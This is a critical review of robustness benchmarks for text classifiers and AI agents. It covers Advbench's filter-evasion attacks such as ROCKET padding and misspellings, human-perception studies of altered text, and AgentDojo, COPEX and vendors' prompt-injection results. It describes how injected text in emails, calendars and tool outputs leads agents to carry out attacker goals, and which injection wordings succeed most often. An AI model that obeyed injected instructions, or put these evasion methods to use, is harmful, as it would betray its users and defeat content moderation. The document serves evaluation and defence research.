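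The two models differ by only six answers, too few for a firm comparison. Zhao and Yang say the confidence intervals with and without false claims don't overlap, but in their table this is true only for Mistral 7B. The gap between flip rate and accuracy drop is much clearer, because both models changed at least twice as many answers as the accuracy figures alone would suggest.

Tran found the same thing with commonly confused words, such as "their" and "there", in ARC questions. Net accuracy barely changed for any model, yet around fifty of each model's answers did. A user who gets a wrong answer because of a typo isn't helped when another user's typo happens to produce a right one. Brittlebench's variance split captures changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, but not from one wrong answer to another.

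### What this implies about an attacker

In the worked example, accuracy over the four wordings is 75%, but the model answers only item 1 correctly in all four, so accuracy against an attacker who tries them all is 50%. This stricter figure would be more useful than the brittleness score to someone defending a system. Romanou and colleagues don't report it, although their method collects the data needed to calculate it.

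A large drop on Brittlebench is a warning even if attackers have little access to the model, because anyone can add typos or spaces without knowing its weights or seeing its scores. But Brittlebench counts every wrong answer equally, so a large drop doesn't show whether the errors would serve a particular attacker's goal.

A small drop offers much less reassurance, because an adaptive attacker isn't limited to preset changes. In Zhao and Yang's study, one false sentence, even with a warning attached, did about five times as much damage as a change of vocabulary. Tran's tool can also hide instructions in invisible characters, but he excludes such edits from robustness testing because they change the task. A model's score on typos and paraphrases is therefore no evidence of whether it would follow those hidden instructions.

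## Advbench: attacks on spam, abuse and misinformation filters

Advbench covers attacks on filters that people have a reason to evade, such as spam filters and hate-speech detectors. The suites described so far use tasks such as sorting film reviews and answering exam questions, where few people gain anything from a wrong answer. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) introduced Advbench in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, where they argued that most research on adversarial text is of little use for understanding security because it assumes attackers who don't behave like real ones.

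Advbench tests classifiers and is separate from AdvBench, a later list of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether chat models refuse. *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) explains that an attack on a classifier tries to make it give the wrong label, while a jailbreak tries to make a chat model produce forbidden content.

### The argument, premise by premise

Chen and colleagues distinguish four roles for adversarial text. It can reveal security problems, measure how a model copes with unfamiliar input, help explain a model's decisions, or serve as extra training data. They say most earlier work mixes these roles up. Small, careful changes make sense for training data, which should be high quality, but someone trying to get past a filter has other priorities.

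The Advbench paper's first premise is that security tests should use tasks that attackers care about. Of the eleven earlier attack papers in its survey, only three included fake news or hate speech. The rest used tasks such as sentiment analysis and sorting news by topic.

The second premise is that attackers usually see only a model's decisions. Chen and colleagues add that attacks that need confidence scores but not weights are useful to hardly anyone, since outsiders see only decisions and developers can fully inspect their own models. This is slightly overstated, because a commercial moderation service may return a score with every query. A defender may also have good reasons to prepare for a better-informed attacker.

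Third, attackers can't make many queries. Chen and colleagues say that methods needing hundreds of queries per text are unlikely to be used in practice, and Na and colleagues add that so many attempts could look suspicious. Both claims are plausible, but neither paper includes data on how many attempts real platforms tolerate.

Chen and colleagues also assume that attackers needn't be experts. People who post hate speech try out tricks without knowing anything about language processing. The paper cites a 2019 study of images advertising illicit services, which found that real advertisers used simple methods rather than those in the computer-vision literature.

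The paper's title comes from the last premise. An attacker wants to pass the filter and deliver a message, and can do both without hiding the changes to the text. This contradicted the prevailing view. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) had said that practical attacks needed "unperceivable" and grammatically correct changes, and in 2023 *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* still called imperceptibility necessary.

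Chen and colleagues therefore rank an attacker's goals, putting fooling the filter, keeping the message and using few queries ahead of small changes and good writing. They concede that fluent spam and fake news get better responses, so the ranking matters only when an attacker has to trade one goal for another.

### Five tasks and ten datasets

| Task | Dataset | What the filter has to recognise |
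|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | LUN | satire, hoaxes and propaganda among news articles |
| | SATNews | satire among news articles |
| Disinformation | Amazon-LB | unverified reviews of luxury beauty products |
| | CGFake | computer-generated product reviews |
| Toxic content | HSOL | hateful or offensive tweets |
| | Jigsaw2018 | toxic comments on Wikipedia |
| Spam | Enron | spam among one company's emails |
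| | SpamAssassin | spam among emails from a public collection |
| Sensitive information | EDENCE | sensitive passages in Enron emails |
| | FAS | passages in Enron emails about certain accounting matters |

These tasks are closer to security than classifying film reviews is, but some of the data fits them only loosely. For example, writers of openly satirical news aren't trying to evade a misinformation filter, and an unverified review isn't necessarily fake. For the spam datasets, Chen and colleagues kept only the body of each email, without the subject and address that a working spam filter could use. The sensitive-information task makes sense if the attacker is an insider trying to get a document past leak-detection software.

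Chen and colleagues trained a BERT filter for each dataset. The filters' accuracy on unaltered text ranged from 92.1% to 99.7%. BERT was already old in 2022, and they acknowledge that they tested no other model.

### ROCKET

Chen and colleagues wrote a simple attack called ROCKET to imitate ordinary attackers. It pads the text with harmless words, then makes random spelling changes to a few words at a time, checking the result against the filter after each attempt, until the text passes or the attempts run out.

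They drew the rules from real users' posts, practitioners' experience, research papers, reports of adversarial competitions and their own intuition. The paper gives five real cases, all from Chinese social media. These cases show that people use such tricks, but not how often, or whether ROCKET's mixture of them is typical.

ROCKET is simple, but it also takes preparation. Chen and colleagues chose the padding by counting which words were common in the harmless examples for each task, and set the amount partly according to how well the attack worked. An attacker would need labelled data and a filter to practise on to do the same. The reported query counts cover only the final attacks, not this tuning.

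### Results on each dataset

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, with the average number of queries in brackets. All the attacks had access only to the filter's decisions. The results for DeepWordBug, which misspells words, are for the stronger of its two settings.

| Dataset | Average words per text | ROCKET | DeepWordBug | BERT-ATTACK | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL | 14 | 72.4% (18.5) | 85.4% (21.7) | 56.8% (139) | 10.4% (78.5) |
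| EDENCE | 22 | 84.5% (21) | 79.9% (27) | 90.3% (141) | 23.9% (95) |
| FAS | 29 | 82.0% (53) | 77.6% (40) | 92.4% (306) | 17.4% (131) |
| Jigsaw2018 | 58 | 64.2% (79) | 57.6% (46) | 40.4% (451) | 12.5% (202) |
| CGFake | 67 | 97.2% (37) | 68.8% (75) | 94.6% (401) | 18.2% (360) |
| Amazon-LB | 100 | 38.7% (219) | 12.4% (162) | 43.0% (1,625) | 9.0% (740) |
| SpamAssassin | 309 | 1.1% (60) | 0.0% (264) | 2.2% (4,336) | 0.2% (962) |
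| Enron | 312 | 6.5% (57) | 0.0% (182) | 1.4% (2,955) | 0.1% (682) |
| LUN | 499 | 7.2% (300) | 0.2% (287) | 7.0% (3,967) | 0.4% (1,294) |
| SATNews | 647 | 4.4% (324) | 1.9% (431) | 30.6% (5,102) | 2.9% (1,889) |

On HSOL, ROCKET succeeds seven times as often as TextFooler with about a quarter of the queries. This fits the claim that crude methods can beat sophisticated ones when the attacker sees only the model's decisions. But DeepWordBug, an existing academic attack, does even better on HSOL. ROCKET has the highest success rate on only four of the ten datasets, and BERT-ATTACK on five.

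ROCKET's advantage over BERT-ATTACK is its cost. Averaged over the ten datasets, their success rates are almost identical, at 45.8% and 45.9%, but ROCKET needs about 117 queries per text and BERT-ATTACK about 1,942. The query averages include failed attempts, since attacks that never succeeded still have one. Cost and success can therefore be combined:

$$\text{queries per success} = \frac{\text{average queries per text}}{\text{attack success rate}}$$

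On HSOL, ROCKET and DeepWordBug each use about 25.5 queries per success, and TextFooler uses about 750. On SATNews, BERT-ATTACK succeeds seven times as often as ROCKET but uses about 16,700 queries per success, compared with ROCKET's 7,400. On SpamAssassin, even ROCKET uses about 5,500.

The older attacks may look worse here than they should. TextFooler normally uses confidence scores to decide which words to change, and Chen and colleagues had to run it without them. Their survey lists a 2021 attack that Maheshwary and colleagues designed for decision-only access, but Chen and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

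### What an average over tasks hides

ROCKET's average success rate of 45.8% is a poor estimate of its success against almost every filter in the suite. It averages 80% on the five datasets with the shortest texts and 5% on the four with the longest. The overall figure therefore greatly overstates the risk to a spam filter and understates it for a filter that moderates short comments.

The average also depends on which datasets the builders chose. If they had replaced the two spam collections with two others on which ROCKET succeeded 80% of the time, its average success rate would have risen from 46% to 61% with no change to the attack or to any filter.

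Chen and colleagues attribute the attacks' failures to decision-only access and to features of the tasks, and note that the filters are very accurate. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the CGFake filter classifies 99.1% of unaltered reviews correctly, yet ROCKET beats it 97.2% of the time. Text length fits the results better. A long email gives a filter many clues, and changing a few words leaves most of them in place. But length and task vary together in Advbench, so only a test on short spam, such as text messages, could separate their effects.

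### How much access and budget matter

Na and colleagues reran several of the older attacks on eight of Advbench's datasets with a limit of ten queries. On HSOL, DeepWordBug's success rate was 7.1% and TextFooler's was 0.2%. Neither attack ever succeeded on either spam dataset. Chen and colleagues had reported a rate of 85.4% for DeepWordBug on HSOL, and the drop is large even if the target models differed, as they may have. DeepWordBug's searches on HSOL had averaged about 22 queries, so a filter that blocked an account after ten failures would have stopped most of them.

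Attacks can succeed more often when they have more access to the detector. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which TextFooler succeeded 96.5% of the time against a moderation detector, using 296 queries per text. This isn't directly comparable to the 10.4% on HSOL, because Advbench used different texts and a different detector. But if TextFooler had its usual access to the detector's scores, that would probably explain much of the gap.

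Some attackers may not need to query the target filter at all. Na and colleagues developed an attack, Q-faker, on a surrogate model trained for the same task with different data, and gave it one attempt at the real filter. It succeeded 54.6% of the time on EDENCE and 43.3% on FAS, the sensitive-information datasets, but only 5.1% and 0.7% on the spam datasets. The EDENCE and FAS figures may overstate its success because Q-faker keeps roughly the first half of a text and writes a new ending. If the sensitive passage was in the second half, letting the new version through was correct.

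### Whether the message survived

Chen and colleagues consider an attack to have failed if it passes the filter but loses its message. They gave three annotators 100 pairs of original and altered texts for each attack and task. The annotators scored each altered text 0 if none of the harmful meaning remained, 1 if the meaning was ambiguous and 2 if it was fully preserved.

| Attack | Fake reviews | Toxic content |
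|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | 1.78 | 1.98 |
| DeepWordBug, weaker setting | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 2.00 | 1.03 |
| PWWS (synonyms) | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| TextFooler | 1.71 | 0.87 |
| SememePSO | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.45 | 0.35 |

This is the best evidence for the argument. BERT-ATTACK matches ROCKET's average success rate, but on toxic content it does so largely by removing the abuse. DeepWordBug's 85.4% on HSOL also looks less impressive because the typical result at that setting was ambiguous. AdvGLUE's annotators had rejected many word-level attacks too, but the problem is more serious here because a message that is no longer abusive is useless to someone trying to send abuse.

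The scores for fake reviews are less informative because the annotators judged whether a review was still inauthentic, which misspelling it is unlikely to change. They weren't asked whether a shopper would believe the review.

ROCKET got a near-perfect score on toxic content because it left the tweets almost unchanged and added padding, so their meaning survived. The paper's illustration of a realistic attack adds the word "peace" three times to an offensive sentence, but in the experiments Chen and colleagues added it 180 times. With a space after each, that comes to 1,080 characters, nearly all of the average edit of 1,083 characters on HSOL.

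That makes it doubtful that ROCKET resembles a real attack on Twitter, where posts were limited to 280 characters in 2022. A trivial rule could also catch 180 repetitions of one word. The 72.4% shows that padding can easily change a BERT filter's output, but the result would be more relevant to real tweets if the padded text had to fit within the character limit.

The padding also misled an automatic measure of quality. ROCKET's texts scored as more fluent than the originals under a language model, which surprised Chen and colleagues, who suggested that such models had seen a lot of informal writing. Repetition is a more likely cause, because the next "peace" is very easy to predict after the first few copies. The apparent improvement was greatest on the two datasets with 180 copies.

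The Advbench researchers also tested a defence that finds rare words and replaces them with common ones. On HSOL it detected 86% of TextFooler's successful texts, 30% of ROCKET's and 1.4% of those from DeepWordBug's stronger setting. The defence was designed for word substitutions, and these results show that a defence against academic attacks may fail against simple misspellings. The researchers didn't try a spelling checker, which would be the obvious remedy.

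### The objection that readers notice

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, take nearly the opposite view of what makes an attack realistic. Many malicious texts still have to influence a reader after they pass the filter. A phishing email in strange English won't persuade its reader, and hate speech that no longer reads as hateful doesn't serve its purpose. They therefore require an altered text to keep its original label and seem natural, meaning that people don't suspect a computer of altering it.

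Researchers ran nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers for film and business reviews, then showed a sample of the successful texts to 378 adults. About half were recruited through a crowdworking site and the rest through university networks and social media. Each participant read five altered texts mixed with five originals, identified the sentiment of each, rated its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Participants then tried to find the changed words in four more altered texts, knowing how many there were. Finally, they compared those four texts with the originals.

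| Measure | Altered texts | Original texts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants gave the correct sentiment | 71.9% | 88.8% |
| Participants thought a computer had altered the text | 60.3% | 21.4% |
| Clarity of meaning, from 1 to 4 | 2.60 | 3.44 |

When participants knew how many words had changed, they identified 52% of the changed words. Participants suspected 87% of the altered texts rated least clear but only 25.5% of those rated clearest, which is close to the rate for unaltered texts.

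Dyrmishi and colleagues say that the attacks changed the class readers perceived in 28% of the altered texts. But participants also disagreed with the label on 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points. Participants gave the correct sentiment for 55% of the texts from BAE and CLARE, which use language models to suggest words, compared with 86% for TextFooler and 87.5% for IGA, an evolutionary method. The results for TextFooler and IGA were not significantly worse than those for the originals.

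Differences between the tasks probably explain the gap between TextFooler's 86% and its poor score on toxic content in Advbench. A review can lose much of its exact meaning and still be favourable, whereas replacing one offensive word can remove all the abuse from a tweet. How well an attack preserves sentiment is therefore weak evidence of how well it preserves abuse.

Several features of the study probably made the alterations easier to notice than they would be in an inbox. Participants were first told that a program had replaced words in some texts, and half of the texts in the first part were altered. About 27% of the judgements in that part concerned texts with 35–40% of their words changed, and only 13% concerned texts with 10% or fewer changed. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021), where attacks changed about 10% of the words, people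 classified altered and original texts about equally well and rated their writing similarly.

The study covers only word replacement in English sentiment texts of up to 50 words. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out misspellings because readers notice them easily and spelling checkers can undo them. Their results therefore don't directly measure the character changes and padding that ROCKET uses.

Their conclusion about grammar may be backwards. They report that grammar errors don't make a text seem more suspicious, because participants suspected 44.6% of the texts in the "yes" column and 73.0% of those in the "no" column. But the questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" should mean it did. If so, errors did raise suspicion. The same mix-up would explain why participants seemed to report fewer errors as more words changed, while a grammar checker found more.

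Bad grammar doesn't prove that a machine made the changes. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who substituted words themselves added grammar errors to 34.7% of the texts, compared with 22.4% for the automatic attack SememePSO.

### How success falls under stricter rules

If attackers do need convincing text, the published success rates are too high. When Morris and colleagues applied stricter rules to TextFooler, its success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on each of their five datasets, which suggests how large the overestimate is.

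| Dataset | Success with the original rules | Success with stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI, sentence inference | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI, sentence inference | 95.1% | 14.8% |

They then removed one rule at a time. Without the grammar checker, the attack's success rate rose by less than two points on every dataset. Without the requirement that each new word be very close in meaning to the old one, it rose to between 53% and 87%. Most of TextFooler's original success therefore depended on loose synonyms. A grammar rule alone would have stopped few attacks, even though half of TextFooler's texts contained more grammatical errors than their originals.

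Morris and colleagues also asked people to tell altered film-review sentences from real ones. Under the original rules, judges flagged 57% of the altered sentences and 19% of the real ones. Three years later, Dyrmishi and colleagues found similar rates, 60% and 21%, with more attacks and many more people, so the basic finding is fairly secure, at least for readers who are looking for alterations. Under the stricter rules, the overall accuracy of Morris and colleagues' judges fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%. An attack can be made hard to notice, but it then works on far fewer texts.

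A success rate of about 10% may be enough for some attackers. Someone with a thousand versions of an advertisement can send the hundred or so that pass, but a rate that low is a much bigger obstacle for someone who needs one particular document to get through. These figures also assume that the attacker can see the model's scores, so they probably overstate the success of an attacker who sees only its decisions.

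### When a visible change matters

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Dyrmishi and colleagues say the right criteria depend on the threat model, and Chen and colleagues accept that fluency helps some attackers. How much fluency matters depends on what the text has to do after it gets through the filter.

| The attacker's text | What it needs from the reader | Cost of an obvious alteration |
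|---|---|---|
| Abuse | to understand it | low |
| A leaked document | to recover the information | low |
| A spam advertisement | to respond | moderate |
| A fake review or news story | to believe it | high |
| A phishing email | to trust the sender | high |

The victim of an insult understands it despite a stray space or symbol, and may not care how it got past the filter. Someone who receives a leaked document or downloads a pirated PDF will put up with alterations that leave the contents readable. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that such attacks work. Over 86% of readers recognised its visibly altered harmful text, but thirteen moderation systems detected it less than 1% of the time. A benchmark that required changes to be imperceptible would exclude these attacks and make the filters look safer than they are.

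Fake news, fake reviews and phishing are different because they have to persuade a reader. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a later essay by Dyrmishi, compares "You have win the lottery" with a fluent version of the same message and argues that most people would hesitate over the first. A success rate that ignores readers therefore overstates how well these attacks work. Three of Advbench's five tasks (misinformation, disinformation and spam) also depend to some degree on persuading readers, so treating good writing as secondary suits only part of the suite.

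Context also affects what readers notice. Morris and colleagues note that a sentence that looks normal in a young child's homework might look suspicious in an academic paper. Similarly, a few typos may not make a fake review less convincing, since real customers make them too, but they could make readers doubt an email that claims to come from a bank.

The essay argues that visibly altered offensive language won't fool human moderators. That is true of the posts they see, but if the filter passes a post automatically, a moderator may see it only after someone complains, when the target has probably already read it. Visible alterations matter more on platforms where people check posts before publication.

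The essay also notes that the 378-participant study predates the recent spread of language models that write fluent, convincing text. An attacker with such a model can have it write a new message instead of swapping words in an old one, and doesn't have to accept clumsy English to get past a filter. Neither ROCKET nor the nine attacks in the study represent this kind of attacker.

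## AgentDojo: hostile text in the data an AI agent reads

Someone who attacks an AI agent usually wants it to do something, such as forward a private file or pay money into a different account, whereas a spammer only needs a filter to give the wrong label. Agents read emails, web pages and shared documents as they work, and strangers can write some of that material. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions there in the hope that the model will follow them.

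*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the weakness to language models having no formal way to tell instructions from data. The user's request and the contents of an email reach the model in the same form.

Most of the rules for perturbations don't apply to injections. AdvGLUE limited how many words an attack could change and asked people whether the correct answer had stayed the same. An injection adds a new passage, which can be long and conspicuous because the user may never see it. It also leaves the correct answer unchanged, since a user who asks how many appointments she has today should get the same number whatever an outsider has written in her calendar. The attacker wants a separate action, which the agent can carry out while still answering the user correctly.

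### Tasks, tools and 629 cases

AgentDojo simulates four settings where an agent might work. Each has its own tools (functions that the agent can call, for example to search a calendar), a list of user tasks and a list of attacker goals.

| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
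| Travel booking | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A security case pairs one user task with one attacker goal from the same setting, so the last column is the product of the two before it. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

For each case, AgentDojo fills a simulated setting with invented emails, appointments or transactions. Some fields, such as the body of an email, are placeholders, and the attack writes its text into the ones the agent will read while doing the user's task. The task can take up to 18 tool calls, each of which may change the simulated data. Afterwards, one short program checks whether the agent did what the user asked, and another whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using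 a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

### The three scores

- **Usefulness without attack** (the paper's "benign utility") is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- **Usefulness under attack** is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any side effects that the attacker wanted.
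- **Attack success rate**, as in other agent tests, is the share of security cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

Suppose a user asks how many appointments she has today, and the answer is three. Without an attack, an agent that replies "three" earns credit on the first score. Now suppose an outsider has sent her an invitation and used its description to try to get the agent to add a team lunch to the calendar.

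| What the agent does | Useful under attack? | Attack succeeded? |
|---|---|---|
| Replies "three" and adds nothing | yes | no |
| Replies "three" and adds the lunch | no | yes |
| Adds the lunch and never replies | no | yes |
| Stops without doing either | no | no |

The last row shows why attack success isn't enough on its own to judge an agent. An agent that abandoned its task whenever it read something odd would get a perfect security score, but anyone could stop it from working by sending an odd email.

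### Results from 2024

Debenedetti and colleagues tested ten models, all now old, with a generic message telling the agent to do another task before the user's. The table gives results for eight of them, in percent.

| Model | Useful without attack | Useful under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2 | 51.2 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o | 69.0 | 50.1 | 47.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6 | 52.5 | 11.3 |
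| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4 | 54.1 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6 | 28.9 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9 | 34.7 | 8.4 |
| Command R+ | 25.4 | 25.1 | 1.0 |

Command R+ has the lowest attack success rate and is also the least useful. A model that often fails at its user's tasks will often fail at the attacker's too, even when it tries to follow the injection. This is why Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Claude 3 Opus is an exception. It was almost as useful as GPT-4o, but attacks on it succeeded less than a quarter as often.

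The paper's introduction says that attacks succeed against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, but its table shows attack success rates of 34% and 48% for the two most useful models. The lower figure may be left over from an earlier version.

The attack's success rate against GPT-4o, 47.7% overall, also varied widely between settings. It was 92% in the Slack setting, where attackers control a large share of the text that the tools return, which implies about 39% for the other three settings combined. One attacker goal in the travel setting was never achieved, because it requires two unrelated actions and the agent often carried out only one. The checking program counts that as a failed attack, though the victim might well have been harmed.

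The published margins of error for the first score are too small. GPT-4o's 69.0% matches 434 out of 629, so AgentDojo seems to count each user task once for every attacker goal it is paired with. This makes the first two scores easy to compare, but it treats repeats of the same task as new evidence. The paper gives a margin of 3.6 points, but 97 separate tasks would justify a margin of about 9.

### How much the wording matters

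Debenedetti and colleagues tried four wordings of the injection on GPT-4o. Three succeeded in 4% to 6% of cases and the fourth in 47.7%. (One table prints 57.7% for the fourth, which must be a misprint, because it is higher than the score for the best of all four.) Testing with only one of the weaker wordings would have made GPT-4o look fairly safe.

The strongest attack wording addresses the model and the user by name. It succeeded 45.8% of the time with neither name, and the correct names added only about two percentage points. Getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%, so an attacker who doesn't know which model the victim uses would do better to leave its name out.

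The success rate rose to 57.6% when the researchers counted a case as broken if any of the wordings worked. Carlini and colleagues recommend this rule for attackers who can try several wordings.

### Why a fixed test flatters a defence

Developers can tune a defence, deliberately or not, until it stops every attack in a fixed public test. The attack wordings in AgentDojo have been public since 2024, so newer models may have learned to recognise them in training.

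*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against two defences that had held AgentDojo's fixed attacks to success rates as low as 1%. Only the adaptive test is good evidence of how a defence would perform against an attacker who studies it.

Models can show the same pattern without any added defence. CAISI, a US government centre within NIST, found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor. When CAISI developed new attacks for the upgraded model, the success rate rose sharply.

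Debenedetti and colleagues anticipated this problem and built AgentDojo as a framework that other researchers could add attacks to. One defence they tested repeats the user's request after each tool call. It raised GPT-4o's usefulness without attack from 69.0% to 85.5%, but attacks still succeeded 27.8% of the time. They warned that this defence probably wouldn't withstand an adaptive attacker.

Another of their defences restricts the agent's tools instead of trying to recognise hostile text. Before reading any outside data, the agent chooses the tools it will need and gives up the rest. An agent that keeps only the tool for reading email can't send any, however persuasive the injection. This cut attack success to 7.5%. But the defence can't help when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, which is true of 17% of AgentDojo's cases, or when the agent can't know in advance which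 tools it will need. Its score therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks, and it would protect much less in an application where most tasks involve sending messages or making payments.

Human attackers are the most direct source of adaptive tests. Dziemian (2026) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models without the user noticing. Every model failed at least some of the time. Participants averaged nearly 600 attempts each, whereas AgentDojo's standard test makes one attempt per case.

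### What developers report

xAI is one of the developers that have published AgentDojo scores. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the benchmark as its test of hijacking, with attack success rate as the main measure. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the rate is 5% for the version that reasons before answering and 1% for the version that doesn't. Five months later, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gave a rate of 33%.

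The increase from 5% to 33% may mean that the model became easier to hijack, which would be alarming, or that xAI switched to a stronger attack. The Grok 4.20 card doesn't say which attack xAI used, which version of the benchmark it ran or how useful the agent remained. GPT-4o's results show that a change of wording alone can produce a larger difference than this one. The safety tests in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) cover jailbreaks but not prompt injection, so that card gives no later figure to compare.

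Other large developers mostly use different tests. A June 2026 comparison by VentureBeat lists AgentDojo for Meta's Llama models, an internal evaluation for OpenAI, and several tests for Anthropic, some of which count success over repeated attempts. Google had published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3. Google claimed in the model card that Gemini 3 was more resistant than earlier models but gave no absolute success rates, as VentureBeat noted in March.

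The results change a great deal when an attacker can try repeatedly. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures from Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 5. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within fifteen attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
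| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of fifteen would succeed $1-(1-0.031)^{15}$, or about 38%, of the time. The actual rate is 20%, probably because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and never in others. The rate for one attempt is therefore not enough to predict the rate for many, so a developer has to measure both.

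OpenAI's own results put the three GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's test, attacks hidden in outside content had average success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Those differences are small and the two tests aren't the same, but a buyer looking for the safest of the three would choose a different model depending on which company's report they used.

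How often attacks succeed also depends on the setting in which the agent works, so a result from one setting does not describe the model in general. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which no attack broke in a restricted coding setting, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

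### COPEX: attacks on the connections between a model and its tools

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. It keeps the surrounding software fixed and changes only the model, so that differences in the results come from the model.

COPEX contains 25 types of attack, each in five versions. Birhan and colleagues ran every version three times on nine models, and the attacks succeeded in 64.4% of the 3,375 trials. They group the attack types by where they enter. Four types enter through the user's request or files the model reads, seven through the client program that connects the model to its tools, eleven through the tools themselves, and three through the network connection.

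| Model | All | Request or files | Client | Tools | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.3 | 33.3 | 38.1 | 44.2 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.1 | 38.3 | 37.1 | 47.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61.1 | 56.6 | 58.1 | 64.9 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.5 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 70.3 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.5 | 75.0 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 68.0 | 76.7 | 69.5 | 65.5 | 62.2 |
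| GPT-4.1 | 73.1 | 55.0 | 86.7 | 69.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 74.1 | 61.7 | 95.2 | 64.8 | 75.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.6 | 75.0 | 98.1 | 73.9 | 80.0 |

These rates are far higher than those in the developers' reports, but the two sets of rates measure different things. Some COPEX attacks control the user's own request, which an outsider who plants text in a web page can't do. One network attack always succeeds because it redirects the connection where the model can't detect it, so the overall rate would be at least 4% even for a perfect model. Birhan and colleagues report results by entry point partly to separate such failures from the model's own mistakes.

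Attacks succeed less often on the two smallest models than on GPT-5.5. As with Command R+, this may reflect incompetence more than caution. One type of attack, which gets the model to make unnecessary tool calls, never worked on either small model but succeeded 80% of the time on GPT-5.5. COPEX's main results don't include a usefulness score that would show which explanation is right.

Small gaps in the table mean little. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, for example, differ by three trials out of 375. The three runs of each version used settings that make a model's output nearly repeatable, so they add less evidence than three different versions would.

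Birhan and colleagues also tried a defence in which another model scans the user's request and the text that tools return. On a subset of eight attack types, it lowered the attacks' average success rate from 80.6% to 41.2%. The attacks were fixed, so the result is open to the same doubt as other static tests, and each version was run only once. When only the request was scanned, one attack's success on GPT-5.5 rose from one trial in five to three in five, more likely by chance than because of the scanner.

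### Fixed checks and model judges

Programs can check whether an agent sent an email, but it is harder to write one that decides whether a reply revealed too much. COPEX uses fixed checks for ten attack types and a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as judge for the other fifteen. (For one of the fifteen, the judge scores only one version and a fixed check scores the rest.)

Birhan and colleagues tested how much the scoring method matters by scoring the same six attack types both ways on four models, with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge.

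| Model | Fixed checks | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Average | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Gemini has the highest attack success rate under fixed checks and Grok has the highest under the judge, so the model that looks worst depends on the method. With 30 trials per cell, a gap of 3.3 points is one trial, and only Grok's difference of four trials is large enough to be interesting. Birhan and colleagues suggest that the judge recognises successes that a narrow check misses. The judge may also count some failures as successes, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

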